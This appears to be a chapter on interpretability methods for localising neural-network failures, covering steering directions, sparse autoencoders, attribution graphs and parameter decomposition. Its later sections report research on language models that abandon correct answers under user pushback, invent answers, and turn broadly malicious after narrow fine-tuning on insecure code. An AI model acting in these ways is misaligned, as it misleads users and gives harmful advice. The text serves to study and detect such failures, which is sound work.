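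As with the backdoored classifiers, the strongest evidence about cause comes from a network that used to work. Engineers can restore an earlier version's weights one layer at a time and see when the old behaviour returns. If restoring one layer is enough, the changes to that layer were probably part of the cause, since those weights did change between the working version and the failing one. *NeuRecover* uses training history in a similar way. According to You and colleagues, it finds a past version that got an input right and compares it with the current one to choose which weights to adjust. They could not apply it to two of the five networks in their tests, one because the saved versions differed too little and the other because no earlier versions were available.

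## Finding failure in patterns spread over many units

Engineers who ablate filters or tune layers are testing the parts defined by the network's design. A failure that is spread across many of those parts can look compact when the network is divided another way. Suppose one layer of the dog classifier has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's activation is on average 0.03 higher in photographs where the classifier misses the dog than in those where it finds the dog. Each activation also varies from photograph to photograph, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1.

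If the network misses half the dogs, a guess based on a single neuron is right only 50.6 per cent of the time. But the small differences add up, as the faint brightness pattern did across 10,000 pixels. The two groups of photographs are 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 standard deviations apart along the direction in which all the neurons rise together, and a cut-off halfway between the groups sorts 93 per cent of the photographs correctly.

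This failure involves 10,000 neurons, but the same activations can be described as a single direction. Whether engineers can localise the failure therefore depends partly on whether they treat neurons or directions as the components. The direction doesn't necessarily cause the failure, though, because later layers might not use it at all.

### The difference between two averages

The simplest way to look for such a direction is to collect cases in which the network fails and cases in which it doesn't, and record one layer's activations in each. If m_fail and m_ok are the average activations of the two groups, then

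d = m_fail − m_ok and u = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, so that u has length 1. A new case with activations h gets the score u·h, which is how far h lies along the direction. Engineers can then remove the direction from h, or add more of it:

removed: h − (u·h)u
added: h + αu

The number α sets how strongly they push the activations, and its sign sets which way. Adding a direction like this is called steering.

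With two neurons, the failing cases might average (4, 3) and the others (1, −1). Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). A new case at (2, 1) scores 2.0, which is slightly closer to the other cases' average score of −0.2 than to the failing cases' 4.8. Removing the direction moves this case to (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

Zero happens to be close to a normal score in this example. If the failing cases averaged 14.8 and the others 9.8, a score of 0 would be unlike either group, and the network might change its answer only because its activations had become abnormal. Engineers could instead set each score to 9.8.

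They also have to test the direction on new cases, because the averages of two groups always differ a little by chance. With 200 photographs in each group, the difference between the averages has a random error of about 0.1 for each neuron. Over 10,000 neurons, these errors form a vector of length 10, more than three times as long as the true difference. The resulting direction separates the 400 photographs almost perfectly, and would do so even if the groups did not differ. It classifies only 67 per cent of new photographs correctly. A direction calculated from 20,000 photographs in each group would classify 92 per cent of new photographs correctly.

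Spurious correlations between activations and a chosen property are more likely in larger networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible correlations of this kind grows with model size.

Testing d on new cases doesn't help if the failures and successes also differ in some other way. If most of the missed dogs stood on grass, d may be a direction for grass, and it will keep predicting failures in new photos as long as the missed dogs are mostly on grass. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, dealt with this problem by comparing failures and successes on the same question. They studied language models that answer a trivia question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. For each question on which a model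 sometimes switched and sometimes held firm, they took the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. They then averaged these differences over all such questions, so the resulting direction can't simply separate hard questions from easy ones.

Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They scored each question with a direction computed from the other questions, then measured the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, which is 0.5 for a useless direction. They had decided in advance to require at least 0.70 and a clear advantage over directions computed from shuffled labels. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed, with values from 0.71 to 0.78. The same method scored 1.00 in every model when used to detect whether the user had objected at all, so the low values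 were probably not due to a broken procedure.

Removing the direction from the 7-billion-parameter model, where it had scored 0.78, cut the rate of switching by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. In the 8-billion-parameter model, where the direction had barely passed, removing it had no detectable effect. The activations in the larger model carried some information about which answers it would abandon, but the model may not have been using that information.

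Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's score predicts whether removing it will matter, but they base this on three removals with wide margins of error. For a small model whose direction had failed the test, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of removal ran from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, which includes the 4.8-point fall found in the larger model.

Steering needs its own comparisons, since any large change to a network's activations might affect its behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering directions with random directions of the same length, with directions from shuffled labels, and with directions that disturb answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while each of the three comparisons shifted it by close to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a run with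 steering strength α = 0, which should change nothing, so any change must come from the software. Engineers also need to measure abilities that should stay the same, because removing a direction might correct a classifier's errors on thirty dogs but cause new errors on two hundred cats.

An average can also miss a failure that takes more than one form. Suppose half of the missed dogs shift the activations by 3 in one direction and half shift them by 3 in the opposite direction. Each failing photograph is easy to recognise, but the shifts cancel in the average, so d is zero. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) handles varied cases by clustering activations and computing a separate steering vector for each input.

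### Dividing up activations, computations and weights

The difference between averages gives one direction for a failure that engineers already know about. Other methods first divide the network's activity or weights into many parts, which engineers then search for the failure.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's activations on many inputs | A long list of feature directions, and the strength of each on any input | Activations it cannot rebuild; how the network computes and uses the features |
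| Attribution graph | One prompt, and a trained substitute for part of the network | Features active on that prompt and their effects on one another | The substitute's errors; why attention heads look where they do |
| Parameter decomposition | The network's weights and many inputs | Simple pieces that add up to the weights, and the importance of each piece on any input | Behaviour lost when "unimportant" pieces are off; which pieces belong together |

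A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few feature directions at a time. In a common version, feature i has a strength zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ), where training sets the vector eᵢ and the offset cᵢ. The autoencoder then computes

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the feature directions, and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most strengths at zero. An autoencoder can have far more features than the network has neurons, so it can separate features that the network holds in superposition. People usually name a feature by reading the inputs on which it is strongest.

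The remainder, h − ĥ, can contain the pattern an engineer is looking for. Suppose h has a length of 10 and the autoencoder captures 95 per cent of its squared length. The remainder has a length of √5, or about 2.2. If the classifier misses the dog because of a shift of 2 along some direction, the whole shift could lie in the remainder, and the engineer would not find it among the named features.

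This is a practical problem in large models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after about 10 per cent of its training.

The list of features also depends on how many the analyst asks for. A method allowed more features may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found this with transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of features in use rose almost in proportion to the number available, so a fault that occupies one feature in a small dictionary might occupy eight in a larger one.

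Attribution graphs use transcoders to follow a computation from one feature to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built them for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's blocks of neurons with 30 million features and added error nodes to make up the difference from the original model. They copied the original's attention patterns without explaining them. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and discarded the weak connections.

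For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin". To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, and the model output "Sacramento". They say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. A failure that depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, or on a feature that should have been active and wasn't, may not appear in a graph.

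Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, V, and writes to one direction in its output, U. A small trained function gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. The method then multiplies the piece by

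m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece has g = 1 and stays on. A piece with g = 0 can take any strength from fully off to fully on, and the output should stay the same. Training rewards pieces that add up to the original weights, reproduce the network's output under these random reductions, and have low importance on most inputs.

The six-weight network has one natural piece for each arrow. When A occurs alone, only A's piece matters. When A and B occur together, both pieces matter, because removing B's piece would raise A's readout from 0.5 to 1. So a decomposition could describe this network perfectly without identifying a faulty piece. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several small networks, including models of superposition like this one.

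Their 2026 paper applies an improved version to a language model with 67 million parameters. The paper found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, with an average of 205 active at each position in a text. In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads. For example, two pieces in one layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". An engineer who divided that layer into heads would call this computation distributed, although it needs only two pieces of the decomposition.

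When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. This increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training. They also searched for the most damaging way to reduce the supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions diverged moderately from the original model's, by 0.83, and after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Reducing some combinations of those pieces can therefore ruin the output, much as removing seventeen of a hundred equal units changed an answer that no single removal could change.

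*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, points out that vectors can add up to a network's weights and still have nothing to do with its mechanisms. Whether the mechanisms of large networks add up to their weights is an open empirical question.

### A name the model recognises

A pattern found by any of these methods may be a signature of a failure, meaning it reliably accompanies the failure. It may also be a handle, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour. It can be both without being a faulty part, because a faulty part must also fail to do what it is supposed to do.

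Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it could find no record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

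When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the same features during the Jordan question sometimes made the model sound unsure.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a mistake they had not caused. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it replied that it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. On this account, the familiar name switched off the model's usual "can't answer" response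 even though the model lacked the answer.

The experiments show that changing the "known" features can change this behaviour. Establishing that these features are a signature of hallucination would require many more cases, including ones where the model answers correctly about familiar names, because the features are active then too. The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect.

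Whether the "known" features are a faulty part depends on what they are supposed to indicate. For Karpathy, they were correct if they indicate that a name is familiar, but incorrect if they indicate that the model can answer the question.

### Misrepresentation and the disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor identified this difficulty in theories of the mind. On a simple causal theory, a brain state represents whatever causes it, so a state caused by dogs represents dogs. But in poor light, a horse may cause the same state. Intuitively, the state then misrepresents the horse as a dog. The theory implies instead that the state represents "dog, or horse in poor light", which makes it correct in both cases. The same reasoning applies to any other cause, so the state can never be wrong. Landau and Keren apply this argument, known as the disjunction problem, to neural networks, and argue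 that correlations between activations and the world can't settle what the activations represent.

The problem affects any count of a network's internal mistakes. Suppose the "known" features are active on 1,000 questions about familiar people, and the model can answer 900 of them correctly. These activations fit at least three readings of what the features mean. The features misrepresent 100 cases if they mean "I can answer this", but none if they mean either "this name is familiar" or "I can answer this, or the name is merely familiar".

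One reply, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and feedback can supply the function without biological evolution. They also stress that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. In Claude, later features use the "known" features to determine whether the model holds back an answer. That use makes sense if the "known" features indicate that the model can answer, so on this reading they misrepresented the Karpathy question.

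This reply faces the same difficulty as the case of the agents that ran past the coin. If training rarely included questions that the model couldn't answer about people whose names it recognised, then recognising the name and being able to answer went together, and the training history fits both readings. If training often included such questions and penalised invented answers, it pushed the features towards indicating what the model can answer. Engineers with access to the training data could check which was the case.

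Jacqueline Harding gives more practical conditions in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). A component represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the component can misrepresent the property. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the activations, can test whether they carry the information. Engineers can test whether the network uses the information by removing it and measuring the network's performance. To test for misrepresentation, they can alter the activations to indicate something false and see whether the network acts as if it were true.

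The directions described so far differ in which of these conditions they meet. The direction in the 8-billion-parameter model carries information about which answers the model will abandon, but there is no evidence that the model uses it. The "known" features meet the second condition. Artificially activating them for Michael Batkin made the model behave as if it knew him, which is the kind of result the third condition requires.

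The engineers chose the label "failing", so a direction computed from failing and non-failing cases can be a good signature of failure without representing failure. Suppose a photograph scores high on the direction for missed dogs, but the classifier finds the dog. The engineers' prediction was wrong, but the classifier need not have misrepresented anything, because it may never have used that direction to represent its own failures.

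Even a clear case of misrepresentation may not involve a broken part. A feature that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases may be as accurate as its inputs allow. The remedy might then be to leave the "known" features as they are and give the model more information, such as a feature that tracks which authors' papers it has learned.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the same sort of insecure code was presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change.

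In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect to training on insecure code. They applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model's middle layer and measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered with the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

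The researchers named the most effective of the ten features "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much each rose in nine of those misaligned models.

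Experiments with mixtures of good and bad training data gave better evidence that the feature can reveal trouble. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the researchers' test of misbehaviour. The test began to detect misbehaviour only when the share of bad data was somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent, so in this case the feature revealed the problem before the models' answers did.

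The toxic persona feature can thus be used to steer misbehaviour and, in these models, to detect it, but it is harder to call it a faulty part. A model that predicts text has to represent villains to continue a story about one, and the feature presumably helps with that. It departs from the standard by being active when a user asks for help with a hangover. No single feature accounts for all the misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not give more false information, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm did increase false information. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours matched the mix produced by any one feature.

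Later work suggests that the feature is one part of a wider change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the 200 features that rose or fell most in other models had no obvious connection with misbehaviour. Many dealt with prompt structure or particular words. But in every model, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play became stronger, while features for refusal and empathetic language became weaker.

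If different kinds of bad training produce the same internal change, engineers can look for that change in new models. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in models that they had fine-tuned separately, and used directions from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also share attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

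For each fine-tuned copy, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They moved one head's output at a time from the copy into the original model and measured how far this turned the original's activations towards that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five, out of 368, for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of all three copies sharing even one top-five head would be about one in a thousand. But some overlap is to be expected, because the copies came from the same original model and the researchers used the same answers for each.

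| Training data | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir restored a head by replacing its contribution with the one the original model would have made. They drew the random heads from the same layers as the top five. The drop was large for the financial and sports copies and smaller for the medical one, but the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Moving them from one copy to another recovered 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

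As with the backdoored classifiers, each head can be judged against the original model. By that standard, the five heads in each copy have changed for the worse, and restoring them removes much of the misbehaviour. Of these cases, this one comes closest to finding a faulty part. But 11 to 23 per cent of the answers were still misaligned after that, so the five heads are not the whole fault. If the heads are judged against the fine-tuning data instead, they do what training rewarded, and the broad misbehaviour is more like a side effect, as in Floridi and colleagues' idea of misfunction.

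The directions may also be less stable than these experiments suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. A few well-behaved examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

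That result raises a question about Wang and colleagues' finding that 35 short training steps on secure code removed nearly all of a model's misbehaviour, and that the same amount of good health advice worked almost as well. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. Researchers should therefore test a direction from one model on models with different training data, and on answers of different lengths, before treating it as a general sign of misalignment.

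### Sums worked out from many partial rules

In the two cases above, researchers could partly control the failure through a small set of features or heads. Errors in arithmetic may be harder to control this way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do simple sums using a sparse set of neurons that each apply a rough rule, rather than the carrying procedure children learn at school. For example, a neuron may respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range and then support a set of possible answers. They call this a "bag of heuristics". The model usually gets the sum right because more rules support the right answer than any other. It goes wrong when their combined support for the right answer is too weak.

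*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a comparable division of labour in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, another computes its last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95.

To see how such a system can fail, suppose a model uses three rules to add 68 and 57. The first rule estimates that the answer is in the 120s and adds 1.0 to the score of every number from 120 to 129. The second uses the last digits, 8 and 7, to add a weak 0.3 to every number ending in 5. The third applies whenever both numbers are between 55 and 70, and adds 0.4 to 124, a reasonable guess for such sums.

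| Answer | Rough size | Last digit | Both numbers between 55 and 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (correct) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 124 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 126 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The model answers 124. Switching off the third rule would correct the answer, and an engineer might conclude that this rule was at fault. But if the last-digit rule contributes nothing for sums ending in 4, the model needs the third rule to get 61 + 63 right. Raising the last-digit rule's contribution from 0.3 to 0.5 would correct the original answer just as well. Both changes are ways to change the output, but neither identifies a part that has gone wrong.

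The disjunction problem has little force here, because each rule's response is accurate on the most natural reading. The answer is in the 120s, it ends in 5, and both numbers are between 55 and 70. The third rule's response is more plausibly a piece of evidence that the model weighs against other evidence than a mistaken claim that "the answer is 124", since the rule responds in the same way to 56 + 57, where 124 is even further from the truth.

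The failure may still have a detectable signature. If correct answers usually win by 1.0 or more and this wrong answer won by 0.1, engineers could treat a small margin as a sign that a sum is likely to be wrong and have the model check it with a calculator. The margin depends on every rule that contributes to the two leading answers, so it would help engineers catch the error but not identify a neuron to repair.
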